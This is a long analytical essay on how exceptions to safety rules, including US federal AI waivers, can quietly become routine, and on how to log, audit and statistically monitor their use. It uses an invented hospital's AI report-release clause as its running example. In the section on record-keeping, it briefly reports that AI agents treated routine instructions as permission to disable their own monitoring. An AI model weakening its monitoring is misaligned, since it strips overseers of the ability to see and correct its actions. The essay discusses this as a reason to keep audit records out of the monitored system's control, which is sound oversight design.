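The federal AI waiver requires more work from an agency than most exceptions do, because it involves a written determination, a report to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a public summary and yearly certification. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) closes one gap by requiring agencies to publish the number of waivers even for AI uses that they keep secret. This requirement covers the Pentagon but not intelligence agencies.

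Few agencies had used a waiver by April 2026. One that had, the Energy Department, waived the independent review requirement for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that, according to FedScoop, searches documents for lessons learned. But the department also labels the tool "not high-impact", so it should not have needed a waiver.

Other agencies had not met or documented every requirement, and had no waiver. NASA had not completed the independent review of its only high-impact use, and the State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for two of its uses. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four uses or moved them back to development, so the requirements no longer applied to them. Withdrawing a use this way can be the right response, since the memorandum requires agencies to stop using AI that does not comply.

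Rosendorff and Milner would expect agencies to prefer an easier way out if they have one. Countries can protect an industry without owing compensation by accusing foreign companies of dumping, or selling at unfairly low prices. Some economists call this a "poor man's" escape clause. For a federal agency, the easier way out is to decide that a tool is not high-impact. Under the memorandum, OMB sees the reasoning for this decision only if it asks. The agency must still publish a summary, but it does not have to repeat the decision every year.

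FedScoop reported that high-impact uses made up 12% of the 2025 inventory, compared with roughly 16% for the equivalent categories in 2024. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 445 high-impact uses among 3,611 reported systems. At the 2024 share, about 578 would have been high-impact. But the government changed the criteria between the two inventories, so the difference of 133 does not show that agencies relabeled tools to escape the requirements.

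Agencies made heavy use of an earlier exception that was easier to invoke. ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) reports that 206 higher-risk uses received extensions of up to a year, and describes this as 91% non-compliance. "Non-compliance" is too harsh, because the rules allowed the delay and agencies had had only a few months to prepare. Still, when nine in ten cases rely on an exception, it has replaced the base rule for as long as it lasts.

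Two later developments could make the requirements easier to avoid. In August 2026, the government's personnel office, OPM, advised that AI uses that support the evaluation of job applicants are probably not high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). One memo can affect many agencies' tools at once, and none of them needs a waiver. In October, the Department of Homeland Security adopted a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, even for prohibited uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*). A ban that one official can lift is really a requirement to get that official's approval. The department should describe it that way, even if it needs the provision because no drafter can foresee every emergency.

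| | Live facial recognition (EU) | Article 46 (EU) | High-impact AI waiver (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A court or independent authority | A national regulator | The agency's own chief AI officer |
| What the user must do first | Get authorization, unless the case is urgent | Get authorization, unless police or civil protection face an urgent case | Complete a written risk assessment |
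| What follows an urgent start | A request within 24 hours | A request without undue delay | No separate urgent procedure |
| Cost of a refusal | Stop and delete the data and results | Stop and discard the results | Meet the requirement or stop using the AI |
| When it ends | When the use is no longer strictly necessary | After a "limited period" | When the officer revokes it |

### Who should decide

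The European exceptions require a decision from outside the organization that wants to use the AI, while the American waiver leaves it to the agency's own chief AI officer. An insider understands the system better and can decide faster. But OMB also makes chief AI officers responsible for promoting AI adoption in their agencies. An officer whose success depends on getting tools into use may be a poor judge of whether a safety requirement is an "unacceptable impediment".

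Agencies can correct for this without new legislation. At OPM, a governance board that includes the general counsel and the senior privacy official evaluates waiver requests. The board has to meet only once a quarter, so a request could wait three months, which is acceptable for a planned system but too long in an emergency. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review, but the officer who grants a waiver also decides which circumstances are exceptional.

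Requiring a senior official's approval also discourages requests for exceptions, because most employees would rather meet an ordinary requirement than explain to that official why they can't. The memorandum forbids chief AI officers to delegate waivers, so an agency can grant only as many as one person has time to consider.

This limit fails if the senior person approves every request without reviewing it. It also fails if nobody can reach that person at 3 a.m., because staff will then go ahead without asking. A clause for urgent cases needs a named deputy for every hour of the week, and the deputy should not be the person whose workload the exception would relieve. The invented hospital could reasonably choose the night manager, as long as it doesn't judge the manager on how quickly reports go out.

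For an exception that is rarely needed and could do great harm, a drafter can require approval from two people who report to different managers. If each would wrongly approve 10% of bad requests, and they judge independently, 1% of bad requests would pass both. The benefit shrinks quickly if the second person tends to trust the first, so each should record a decision before seeing the other's.

### Whether expiry dates work

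Many drafters would copy the expiry rule in the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which a national emergency ends after a year unless the president tells Congress, within the last 90 days, that it will continue. President Carter declared one in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties have since renewed the emergency more than 40 times.

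The renewals may be justified, since relations with Iran never returned to normal and the emergency supports sanctions and the handling of old financial claims. But the event that led to the emergency declaration ended within 15 months, and the emergency continued on other grounds. If each renewal had had even a 10% chance of being refused, the chance of 40 renewals in a row would have been only about 1.5%.

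The president both uses the emergency powers and signs the renewal, and the act does not require new evidence. As a check, the act requires both chambers of Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but Congress largely ignored that duty for decades. The check also became weaker after a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, because a resolution to end an emergency now needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In 2019, Congress voted to end an emergency over the border with Mexico, but President Trump vetoed the resolution.

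Britain gave the renewal decision to Parliament instead. In November 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. The act let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. It would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament renewed it, replaced it with similar acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and then passed the Terrorism Act 2000, which has no general expiry date.

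Violence connected with Northern Ireland continued for most of that time, so the need was often real. The regular votes may also have done some good, since the power to exclude people lapsed in 1998, before the rest of the law. But members of Parliament could only accept or reject a renewal order as a whole, not amend it, and few would want to vote down an entire terrorism law because they disliked one power in it.

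These two cases are famous, and emergencies that ended on time attract less attention. In April 2023, for instance, President Biden signed a congressional resolution ending the national emergency over Covid-19. But the two famous cases show that an expiry date can fail to end an exception for 25 years or more, even when everyone follows the procedure. The date guarantees that someone will decide whether to renew the exception, but they may renew it for the same reasons it was first made.

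The EU's delay of its high-risk rules is a milder example. Before the rules applied, every company was in effect temporarily exempt, and the exemption was due to end for most listed uses on August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27 extended it by 16 months, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The legislature explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Companies could hardly comply with standards that did not exist, but those that had prepared for the original date learned that they would have spent less by waiting.

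### Renewal that needs fresh evidence

Some powers with an expiry date can be renewed without a decision. The July amendment gives the European Commission, for five years, the power to limit certain AI Act requirements for products that other EU laws already cover. That power is then "tacitly extended" for further five-year periods unless the European Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the current period ends.

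Default renewal is appropriate when a lapse would cause chaos and misuse would do little harm. The Commission must also report on the power nine months before each period ends, and the Parliament or the Council can revoke it at any time. Most exceptions to a safety rule, though, should expire if no one remembers to renew them.

Small differences in the chance of renewal add up. An exception with a 98% chance of renewal each year has an 82% chance of surviving ten renewals. If the chance is 70%, only 3% of exceptions last that long. A drafter can lower the chance for weak exceptions by making the supporters prove their case again. The hospital's clause might end like this:

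> This clause ends on June 30 unless the medical board votes by then to renew all or part of it for up to six months. Before voting, the board must see how often staff used the clause, what radiologists found when they read the released scans, and what it would cost to meet the ordinary rule instead. A doctor who works in neither radiology nor night management presents this evidence. If the clause ends, the AI system holds all unread reports.

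The board can keep one part of the exception and drop another, which British members of Parliament could not do. At each review, it also has to consider the cost of a third on-call radiologist, because a hospital that could not afford one in January may be able to in June. If the clause required the board to check only whether the shortage continues, the board would not have to consider that cost.

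The expiry date in the last sentence requires preparation. If the board forgets to meet, the clause will expire and patients will be waiting for reports on July 1. Staff might then keep using the expired clause to get those reports out, so someone should warn the board two months ahead and reserve an outside radiologist.

Short expiry periods can leave a board too little time to review each exception. A board with 40 exceptions that expire every six months has to make 80 decisions a year, or about seven at each monthly meeting. If it has half an hour per meeting for them, it can spend about four minutes on each, barely enough to read the evidence. Rosendorff and Milner consider expiry dates and planned renegotiations even more burdensome than escape clauses, at least for governments. A board could give the riskiest exceptions six months and the others two years.

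The board will also have little evidence, because at 20 uses a month the hospital has only 120 cases after six months. If radiologists find no serious miss among them, the true rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Showing that it is probably below 0.5% would take 600 cases without a serious miss, or two and a half years of use. Demanding that much proof at the first renewal would end every rarely used exception, whether or not it was justified, and would favour hospitals that overused theirs, because they would reach 600 cases soonest. The board should therefore ask first whether the need still exists, and compare the misses with those in scans that radiologists read as usual.

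## Recording invocations and detecting growth

Before renewing the exception clause, the hospital's medical board has to see how often staff used it and what radiologists found afterward. The hospital must collect that evidence from the first night, because few people can reconstruct an unanswered phone call six months later. Records are also the only practical way to notice slow growth, since each night looks like the one before even when use is growing 5% a month, a rate at which it triples in less than two years.

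### What to write down

FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, a page from the US government program that vets cloud services, reproduces a federal list of what a computer system's audit record should establish. The list covers the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of anyone involved. It omits the reason for the event, since most computer events don't need one. The record of an exception should also state which trigger the user claimed and what evidence supports the claim, because using an exception requires a reason.

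| Item | Example from the invented hospital |
|---|---|
| Time | First call at 1:10 a.m., report released at 2:14 a.m. |
| Trigger claimed | Neither radiologist answered |
| Evidence | Reference number of the phone system's call record |
| Invoker | The night manager, by name, and the version of the AI system |
| Outcome | What the AI reported, and what a radiologist found the next day |
| Occasions on which the base rule applied | 67 out-of-hours scans that night |

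The evidence should be a reference that a computer can look up. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues), a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, calls this a structured justification. For example, support staff who open a customer's payment details cite a case number, and a program can check that the same customer opened that case. The hospital's program could likewise check that the phone system called each radiologist three times over 60 minutes. If the night manager typed "tried both, no luck" instead, a person would have to investigate.

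The outcome is the field staff are most likely to leave blank, because they learn it only the next day. If radiologists reread 15 of the month's 20 released scans and find no serious miss, the hospital still doesn't know whether there was one in the other five, which may come from the busiest nights. A blank outcome should stay on someone's list until a radiologist fills it in.

The last item is easy to forget because it describes the whole night rather than a single invocation, but nobody can calculate the exception rate without it. If the hospital took only 1,000 scans in a month, 22 uses would be more than double the expected rate, even though the count alone sounds harmless.

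Even a complete count can fail to show that staff are applying the trigger more loosely. Suppose the radiologists become easier to reach, so that only 10 scans a month qualify, but staff also start releasing 10 reports a month after a single unanswered call. The total is still 20, and only the call records would show the change, so someone has to compare them with the trigger.

### Who can change the records

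People who use an exception should not be able to edit the record of its use, and the record must be outside the control of the system it monitors. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

The federal controls that FedRAMP lists include storing audit records on a physically different system, requiring two people to approve any deletion, and alerting someone when logging fails. FedRAMP requires separate storage only for its strictest class of systems. A small hospital may not need every control, but it should at least have its patient record system, not the AI, write an entry whenever a report goes out. The night manager could add a note to the entry but not delete it.

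### Exceptions that nobody declared

All of this assumes that staff declare their exceptions. To find undeclared ones, an auditor can compare a system's activity log with the records of what people were supposed to be doing.

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, tried this with a week of data from the University of Michigan's hospitals, in which about 12,000 users opened or changed patient records 4.5 million times. The log showed who had opened which record, but not why. Fabbri and LeFevre reasoned that the explanation was usually elsewhere in the hospital's database. If Alice had an appointment with Dr. Dave, the appointment explains why he opened her record. An explanation had to connect the patient to the specific person who opened the record, so an appointment with another doctor was not enough unless the database also linked that doctor to Dr. Dave.

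Simple explanations of this kind accounted for 90% of accesses. They worked poorly for nurses, because the appointment table names only the doctor. Fabbri and LeFevre therefore used a program to group staff who tended to open the same patients' records, which raised the share explained to more than 94%. To check that these looser links did not explain everything, they added an equal number of fake accesses that paired users and patients at random. With the broad groups they chose, more than 90% of the first-time accesses the method explained were real.

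Repeat accesses inflate the 94% figure. They made up most of the log, and the method treats an employee's earlier look at a record as an explanation for a later look at the same record. If an employee snoops on a neighbor five times, only the first access needs another explanation. When Fabbri and LeFevre looked only at first accesses and used all the explanations their program had found, they could explain about 73%. Even if only 6% of the 4.5 million accesses are unexplained, that leaves 270,000 a week, far too many to check by hand.

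Most of the remaining unexplained accesses are probably innocent. The departments with the most included anesthesiology and a team of nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital, and the data did not record which patients those nurses had treated. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), a later review, also finds that audit logs often give too little context to interpret an access. An auditor should therefore treat unexplained accesses as a reason to ask questions, starting with the groups that have the most. Often the data will be missing a table that would explain the accesses.

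The comparison is much easier for the invented hospital, because each scan should have either a radiologist's signature or a declared invocation. Suppose its X-ray machines took 2,000 out-of-hours images last month. Radiologists signed 1,962 reports and staff declared 20 exceptions, which leaves 18 scans with neither. If the AI released all 18, the true exception rate was 1.9%, almost twice the declared 1%.

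The comparison should start from the images the machines took, because starting from the reports the hospital issued would miss any that someone had relabeled as "preliminary notes". It should also include the log of who opened each image, since a radiologist who signs a report without opening the scan has made an exception too.

Software can also monitor what someone does during emergency access. *Controlling break-the-glass through alignment* (2013) proposes a system that compares the steps people take with the specified process, including steps they swap or replace, and revokes the emergency permission when they deviate too far. That could work well against someone who opens one record in an emergency and then starts browsing others. But emergencies also make people depart from the process for good reason, and cutting off a doctor's access during one could do more harm than letting an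 employee browse. Where an interruption is dangerous, the software should alert a person and leave the access in place.

### Emergency access to software

Companies that run large computer systems have the same problem as hospitals with locked records. Engineers normally work through tools that allow only certain actions, but a faulty update can lock everyone out, including the people who could repair it. The engineers then need a way around the controls. Google, like many hospitals, calls this breakglass.

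Barrett and colleagues recommend limiting breakglass mostly to the team responsible for keeping the service running, monitoring every use closely, and testing it regularly so that it works when needed. A team might review the past week's uses at its weekly meeting. Colleagues know the work well enough to notice when someone repeatedly opens a system without a reason. Reviewing uses together also pushes the team to improve its ordinary tools, because a task that keeps requiring emergency access probably needs a safer tool.

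Colleagues are not always the best reviewers, because they may like the person concerned, and an attacker who takes over accounts in several teams might do only one or two odd things in each. Google therefore has a central team look for security breaches. Approval in advance can also fail, because an engineer may not dare to refuse a manager standing at their desk. Barrett and colleagues suggest independently auditing some or all of these approvals.

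They also warn that without a culture that takes audits seriously, reviews can become rubber stamps and breakglass use can become "an everyday occurrence". Frequent use also makes the logs less informative, because the entry for an open-ended emergency session may record little more than that it began, whereas a log of narrow commands records exactly what someone did.

Google's account of its current practice, updated in June 2026, describes stricter controls than the book does. An engineer who wants temporary access to a protected role needs a business reason and another person's approval, and the access typically lasts less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing emergency. Google monitors these grants in real time. It also manually audits each grant for the most sensitive roles, with the aim of making such grants less frequent.

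Google lets people act without a second person's approval only when they would otherwise be locked out. It keeps the keys for this offline in tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session. That seems a sensible last resort, because nobody can use a broken approval system to approve its repair.

Google calls grants for its most sensitive roles "exceedingly rare" but gives no number, so outsiders cannot tell whether use has fallen. Still, the weekly review is easy to copy. At 20 uses a month, the hospital would have about five to discuss each week. If two of them happened because the phone system had a radiologist's old number, someone could correct it the same day. The hospital can't remove the need for its exception as thoroughly as a software company might, because it can't create more radiologists.

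### When growth is more than chance

Use will vary from month to month even if nothing has changed, so the hospital needs a way to separate growth from luck. The usual tool is a control chart, which plots each month's count against a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed. The limit is normally three standard deviations above the expected count. With 2,000 scans and an expected rate of 1%, it is

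20 + 3 × √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 33.35.

A month with 34 uses would therefore call for an explanation. The hospital should recalculate the limit for each month's number of scans. With 4,000 scans it would be 58.9, so an outbreak that doubled the workload would not trigger an alarm by itself. The lower limit is 6.65. A month with only six recorded uses might be good news, but it might also mean that staff or software have stopped recording them.

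A control chart works well for detecting sudden changes. If an on-call post fell vacant and use jumped to 200, the hospital would know within the month. But the chart compares each month's count with the limit separately, and NCSS's *P Charts*, a statistical software manual, warns that this kind of chart is poor at detecting gradual drift. Suppose use grows by 5% a month from a starting level of 20. The expected count is 21 in month 1 and 32.6 in month 10. It passes the limit only in month 11, at 34.2, when use has already risen by 71%.

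A cumulative sum catches slow growth sooner because it carries evidence over from one month to the next. Each month, the hospital adds the number of uses to a running total and subtracts a fixed reference value. It resets any negative total to zero so that earlier quiet months don't hide later growth. The hospital investigates when the total passes a threshold.

The reference value depends on how much growth the hospital wants to detect. Suppose it wants to distinguish the expected 20 uses a month from 30, the cap in the rewritten clause. In the Poisson model, which is standard for counts of rare events, the chance of exactly *y* uses when the expected number is λ is e^(−λ) × λ^*y* / *y*!. Dividing the chance at 30 by the chance at 20 gives e^(−10) × 1.5^*y*. The two chances are equal when *y* × ln(1.5) = 10, so the reference value is

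(30 − 20) / ln(30/20) = 24.66.

Thus 24 uses in a month are slightly more likely if the true level is still 20 than if it has risen to 30, while 25 are slightly more likely if it has risen. Heidema, Stoepker and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisson CUSUM Chart for Monitoring Small Counts*, give the same formula and note that it maximizes the method's power to detect the chosen increase.

If the expected count grows by 5% a month, the total stays at zero through month 4, while the expected count is still below 24.66, and then rises to 0.9, 3.0, 6.5 and 11.4 in months 5 to 8. With a threshold of 11, the hospital would investigate in month 8, three months earlier than with the control chart. At a total of 11, the counts since the total last left zero are about 86 times as likely at a level of 30 as at 20.

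Actual counts will vary around these expected values, so either method could raise an alarm some months earlier or later, and the cumulative sum will not always be three months faster.

### The price of an early warning

A lower threshold gives an earlier alarm but more false ones. Statisticians usually choose the threshold by deciding how long, on average, the method should run before a false alarm. The table gives approximate figures for the hospital, assuming the uses are independent.

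| Method | Alarm if use grows 5% a month | Average time between false alarms if use stays at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum, threshold 5 | Month 7 | 3 years |
| Cumulative sum, threshold 11 | Month 8 | 35 years |
| The clause's cap of 30 | Month 9 | 6 years |
| Control chart, limit 33.35 | Month 11 | 32 years |

Raising the threshold by one unit makes the time between false alarms roughly 1.5 times as long. Here, a threshold of 5 detects growth only one month earlier than a threshold of 11 and produces more than ten times as many false alarms. Staff who have investigated several false alarms will take the next alarm less seriously, so 11 looks like the better choice. If each release could cause severe harm, detecting growth a month earlier might be worth the additional false alarms.

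The hospital should keep the cap even though it detects slow growth later than the cumulative sum does. Anyone can understand "more than 30", and the medical director doesn't need a statistician to apply it.

All the figures in the table are too optimistic if uses come in clusters, which they probably do. If both radiologists are unreachable for an entire night, about 67 scans qualify, enough to set off every alarm in the table. The hospital should investigate such a night anyway, but it is little evidence of a trend. Charting the number of nights with at least one release, alongside the number of reports, would help to distinguish one bad night from a gradual spread.

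Counting nights produces very small numbers. Heidema and colleagues address this problem with their version of the cumulative sum, which they tested on past reports of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, among international travelers. The method detected nine major outbreaks with one false alarm. It might also suit an exception that staff use every few weeks.

A chart won't help much in detecting growth in an exception as rare as a defense ministry's waiver. If a ministry expects two waivers a year and grants four, the increase could easily be chance, since the probability of four or more is 14%. Someone should examine every waiver instead.

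### Why the baseline should stay where it was

Each of these methods compares current use with a baseline, here 20 uses a month. The most damaging mistake in applying them is to raise the baseline as use grows, because gradual growth then goes undetected.

Suppose use grows by 5% a month, but the hospital starts its control chart only at the end of the first year. An analyst uses the average of those 12 months, 27.9, as the baseline. This raises the upper limit from 33.35 to about 43.6, so month 12's count of 36 looks normal, although it is 80% above the level the board approved. If growth continues, the expected count will not pass the new limit until month 16, when use will have more than doubled.

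The cumulative sum has the same weakness. If the analyst sets it to detect a 50% increase over 27.9, the reference value rises to 34.4, and month 12 adds less than two to the total.

A continuously moving baseline is even worse. *Automated linac downtime tracking across 4 radiation oncology clinics* describes a system that looks for breakdowns of radiotherapy machines by comparing each day with the previous 45. The designers chose a moving baseline so that the limits would adjust to gradual changes in a busy clinic. This makes sense for finding a machine that has suddenly stopped, but an auditor of an exception clause is looking for the gradual change that such a baseline adjusts to.

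If the hospital compared each month's count with the average of the previous three months, growth of 5% a month would not look unusual in the early years, because each count would be only about 10% above that average. The expected count would first pass the limit in month 72. By then the AI would be releasing about 671 of the 2,000 reports on its own, and the base rule would no longer apply to about a third of the scans.

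A baseline taken from other organizations can fail in the same way. *CGR-CUSUM*, a paper on monitoring failures in medical care, notes that a national average is often good enough as a baseline when nobody can find data from a period known to be sound. But if use of an exception grows at every hospital, the average grows too. An English hospital could match the national figure for corridor care and still treat patients in corridors every day.

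There are good reasons to recalculate limits in other settings. AUS-DOH-Safety-and-Quality's *Rebaselining Control Limits*, a guide to charting software, gives the example of a process that staff have deliberately improved. A clinic that has cut its waiting times, for instance, needs new limits to see whether the shorter times are holding. During improvement work, though, NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts* says it often helps to freeze the original average and limits as a stable reference point for later performance. For an exception clause, lowering the baseline after a real improvement is fairly safe because it makes the alarm more sensitive, but raising it needs much more justification.

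Most users of these charts must estimate their baseline from past data. Heidema and colleagues cite a recommendation to collect at least 200 observations first, and show that even this can be too few when counts are small. With monthly data, 200 observations would take nearly 17 years. The hospital doesn't need to wait, because its baseline is the level of use that the board accepted when it approved the clause, based on how often two radiologists should both be out of reach.

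The board may have accepted the wrong number, for instance by assuming that the radiologists' absences were independent. The alarm could then sound in the first month even if nobody had misused the clause. The alarm would still be useful, because the board might have hired a third radiologist if it had known the true need.

The baseline must therefore stay at the level that justified the clause when the board approved it. The simplest way to ensure this is to write the number into the clause, as in "the board expects about 20 uses in 2,000 scans". An analyst could then no longer raise the baseline by updating a spreadsheet, and the board would have to vote for a larger exception and give its reasons.

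## Acting when an exception has become routine

When an alarm or a board's review shows that use of an exception has grown, someone has to find out why before choosing a remedy. A good first step is to check a sample of recent uses against the trigger.

### Checking recent uses against the trigger

Suppose the invented hospital still has its original clause, with the 60-minute wait. Staff now use it to release 100 reports a month, up from 20. An auditor picks 50 releases at random from the past six months and checks each against the phone records. In 30 cases, staff tried both radiologists for the full hour. In the other 20, they either gave up after a call or two, or reached a busy radiologist and released the report anyway.

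That is a failure rate of 40%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%. The auditor therefore can't be sure that most uses meet the trigger, but the hospital already knows enough to act. At a failure rate of 40%, 60 of the 100 monthly releases meet the trigger. Even at 54%, 46 do, more than twice the 20 that the board expected. The hospital therefore has a shortage that ending the misuse would not fix. Checking 200 cases would take four times the work and narrow the interval to about 33% to 47%, but the conclusion would be the same.

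The auditor should also check which shifts the failures occurred on. If 16 of the 20 happened on one night manager's shifts, talking to that manager may be enough. If they are spread across all the shifts, staff probably now share a looser reading of the clause. Some failures may come from faulty equipment, as with the helicopter transponders near Washington.

*Evaluation of Medications Removed from Automated Dispensing Machines Using the Override Function*, by Miller, Shah and colleagues, compared patient charts with all 59 medicine cabinet overrides at a US psychiatric facility from May to July 2006. It judged 50 appropriate and found medication errors in the other nine. Three of the nine had no documented doctor's order, and two involved the wrong drug.

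Miller and colleagues could not judge six of the overrides because nobody had recorded why the patient needed the drug. The 50 overrides counted as appropriate and the other nine add up to the full 59, so these six must be in one of the two groups. If all six are among the 50, the share shown to be appropriate falls from 85% to 75%. An auditor should count cases that can't be judged as a separate group.

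Miller and colleagues checked whether the drug suited the symptoms and matched the doctor's order, but not whether each case was urgent. An override to give the right drug for an itch that could have waited would pass. The facility had a pharmacist on duty at all hours, so the overrides were not due to a pharmacist's absence. More than half took place on the afternoon and evening shift, when most patients arrived, which suggests that workload was part of the cause.

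Staff also skipped other safeguards more often during overrides. They normally scanned about 97% of drug barcodes and patient armbands, but only 63% of the drugs and 58% of the armbands during overrides. The override waived only the pharmacist's check, so an auditor should also look for skipped steps that the exception didn't waive.

An auditor can't rely on the reasons that users select from a menu. Holder (2007), in *Establishing and Managing an ADM Override Compliance System*, describes how anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, became the most common reason for overrides at a Dallas health system, although the patients' diagnoses did not support this. The menu was alphabetical, and nurses were apparently choosing the first item. The health system moved "No Valid Reason" to the top, which made careless answers easier to spot.

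### Matching the response to the cause

| What the sample shows | Likely problem | Response | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most uses fail the trigger | Misuse | Enforce the clause or close it | Use falls, and undeclared exceptions don't rise |
| Most uses meet the trigger | A shortage | Restore the missing people | Use falls as people return |
| Most uses meet the trigger, and the missing people add little | A base rule that is too strict | Test a new base rule and adopt it openly | Staff rarely need an exception |
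| Reviewers cannot tell | Bad wording or poor records | Rewrite the trigger or fix the records, then sample again | Reviewers agree with each other |

Two people can judge the same cases without conferring to find out whether the problem is bad wording or poor records. The problem is the records if the phone log is missing, and the wording if the log is complete but they still disagree. People can agree even on cases that call for medical judgment. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, looked at how often doctors dismiss warnings from prescribing software and whether they are right to do so. The reviewers' agreement scores were between 0.79 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

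The invented hospital needs to get staff to follow the trigger and to restore its on-call cover. Following the trigger should cut use of the exception from 100 a month to about 60, and restoring cover as well should cut it to about 20. If recorded use drops to 20 without any new radiologists, staff may have stopped declaring exceptions, and the auditor should look for scans with neither a signature nor a declared exception.

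### Enforcing or closing the exception

Enforcement is usually the fastest response and takes the fewest resources, and it keeps a base rule that may be protecting people. It is fair only if staff could have known when the exception applied. It also doesn't remove the pressure that led to the misuse, so tighter rules alone may do little.

A surgical intensive care unit run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs tried several ways to reduce cabinet overrides in 2019 and early 2020. According to *Implementation of Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) Initiatives*, one-to-one training for nurses clearly reduced overrides, and the improvement lasted. Revising the list of drugs that nurses could obtain by override had no clear effect. Limiting nurses' access reduced overrides for bags of the painkiller fentanyl but had no clear effect on overrides as a whole. The monthly override rate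 for all drugs, counted from November 2019, fell from 7.63% to 2.90%. Training seems to have come first, leaving fewer unnecessary overrides for the later measures to prevent, so the study can't show that a tighter list is useless.

A children's hospital in Pittsburgh achieved a larger reduction, mainly by making the base rule easier to follow. Esadah, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) report in *Pharmacy Optimization of Antibiotic Verification and Preparation for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* that nurses in its emergency department bypassed the pharmacist's check for 37% of antibiotic orders (513 of 1,388) before the change and 7% (81 of 1,157) after it.

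Previously, a pharmacist reviewed an emergency order only after a nurse phoned or sent a form. Under the new process, pharmacists picked urgent orders from their own queue, prepared the intravenous doses without waiting for a request, and sent them to one fixed place. The hospital estimated that this would add only about 12 intravenous orders a day to the pharmacy's work. The median time before a pharmacist checked an order fell from 21 minutes to seven. Nurses could still take a vial from the cabinet in urgent cases.

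More checking did not noticeably delay treatment. The median time to a patient's first intravenous antibiotic was 50 minutes before the change and 51 after it. The slowest quarter of patients waited at least 83 minutes before and 80 after. Many of the earlier overrides probably saved no time, since even the old check typically took less than half as long as the wait for the drug. But a few very sick children could have had harmful delays that these figures don't reflect. Esadah and colleagues also did not collect data on medication errors, so they could not determine whether the extra checks made patients safer.

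Other hospitals have reported similar reductions. Esadah and colleagues cite an emergency department where overrides fell from 13.3% to 4.3%. The American Hospital Association's *Lean Six Sigma Reduces Risk of Medication Errors* (2016) describes a small hospital that cut overrides by 53%, to 2.8 a day. These results probably overstate what a typical hospital would achieve, because the second account comes from an awards program and hospitals whose efforts failed have less reason to publish.

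Tightening an exception can also block legitimate uses. Martha Jefferson Hospital once let emergency nurses take any drug in the cabinet, then limited them to drugs that a pharmacist had approved for the patient, plus a list for urgent cases. According to Pharmacy Purchasing & Products' *Profiling ADCs in the ED* (2012), the list was too short. The cabinet would not release some drugs that nurses were allowed to give before a doctor saw the patient, such as painkillers for pain in the side, so the hospital added them to the list. Anyone who tightens an exception should plan a review after a few weeks and ask the people who work under it what has gone wrong.

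Closing the exception makes sense when almost none of its uses are genuine. If only two of the invented hospital's 50 sampled releases had been genuine, the same would have been true of only about four of the 100 monthly releases, and a senior doctor could handle those through individual waivers. With about 60 genuine cases a month, closing the exception would leave too many patients waiting.

### Bringing the missing people back

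If most uses of an exception meet its trigger, the people invoking it are doing what the clause allows. When the trigger is a staff shortage, restoring staff addresses the cause and keeps the human judgment that the base rule was meant to provide. The main objection is cost, and sometimes there is nobody to hire.

YouTube went through a shortage of this kind in 2020. Its software normally flags videos that may break the rules and sends them to human reviewers. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says that these reviewers find that millions of flagged videos break no rules each quarter. When the pandemic kept many reviewers at home, the company let the software remove more videos on its own instead of removing only those the remaining reviewers had time to check. It knew that the software would remove some videos that broke no rules.

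YouTube's removals roughly doubled, to nearly 11 million in the second quarter of 2020. In violent extremism and child safety, removals of suspected content more than tripled. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and video reinstatements rose from 41,000 to 161,000, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The success rate of appeals therefore rose from about 25% before the change to about 50% after it.

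Appeals grew roughly in line with removals, so their higher success rate is better evidence of a problem than their number. YouTube reversed about 1.5% of all removals in the second quarter, up from roughly 0.7% in the first. The true share of wrongful removals was probably higher, because fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal. But the 50% success rate can't be applied to removals that weren't appealed, because people who post spam know an appeal would fail.

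The software had the advantage of speed. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views. YouTube also limited the damage from mistakes by mostly not issuing strikes (its formal penalty against a channel) for videos that no person had reviewed, and by assigning more resources to appeals. These are good safeguards for a temporary exception, particularly because YouTube can restore a video, though a news video loses much of its value in a week.

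YouTube then brought human moderators back, as YouGov's *YouTube brings back human moderators* reported. YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that computers lack the human ability to understand cultural context. Wrongful removals may not have been the only reason, since YouTube had already said it would assign reviewers to the most important areas as they became able to work. Still, the company had treated human review as something to restore, and it could do so partly because it had kept measuring what reviewers contributed, through the flagged videos they cleared and the appeals they upheld.

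### Making the exception the new rule

Sometimes an organization learns during a staff shortage that it needs less work from the missing people, or none. It can then replace the base rule so that routine work is no longer treated as an exception, and set safeguards suited to everyday use. The danger is that people come to depend on the exception before anyone has tested it, which makes every alternative look disruptive.

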